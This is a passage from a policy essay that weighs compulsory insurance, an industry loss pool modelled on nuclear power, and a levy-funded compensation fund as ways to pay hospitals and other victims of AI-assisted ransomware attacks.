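Legislators could require providers to carry insurance, as most states do for drivers. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends this for certain AI applications, along with strict liability for some harms. Victims could then collect even if the provider went bankrupt. Insurers that expected to pay for attacks would also have reason to inspect providers' monitoring and charge careless companies more.

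A legislature can require companies to buy insurance, but insurers may not be willing to sell it. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that policies with limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Until then, a high compulsory minimum could force small developers out of business, while a low one would not cover catastrophic losses. An insurance requirement would also do little about model weights published from abroad. And insurance doesn't help victims who can't prove their claims, because a liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable.

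Nuclear power offers a model for covering very large losses. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Frontier AI providers could form a similar pool, which would give each of them a reason to care about the others' safeguards. But this approach would be harder to apply to AI, because reactors are few, licensed and easy to identify after an accident.

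A compensation fund would go further by paying the hospital without requiring it to prove whose model the attacker used. This would be a great advantage in Case 3, where there are no logs. A 1% levy on $100 billion of industry revenue would raise $1 billion a year, enough to cover half the losses of 200 such hospitals. Payment could take months rather than years.

A flat levy charges careful and careless providers the same, so it gives them no reason to improve. One possible remedy is to follow the federal oil spill fund, which can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever caused the spill. An AI fund could do the same when it identified a careless provider, and it would have investigators that a single hospital lacks. It would also need to exclude ransoms, because reimbursing them would reward the criminals, and pay less to hospitals that had neglected basic security.

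It would be harder to decide which attacks qualify. If the fund required proof that AI made a difference, hospitals would again face the argument over the 70% and 90% figures. If any use of AI were enough, the fund might soon cover most cybercrime, given that 84% of the ransomware victims in Semperis's survey said their attackers had used it. AI companies would then pay for many break-ins that would have happened without AI. Taxpayers or software makers could reasonably share the cost of such a fund.
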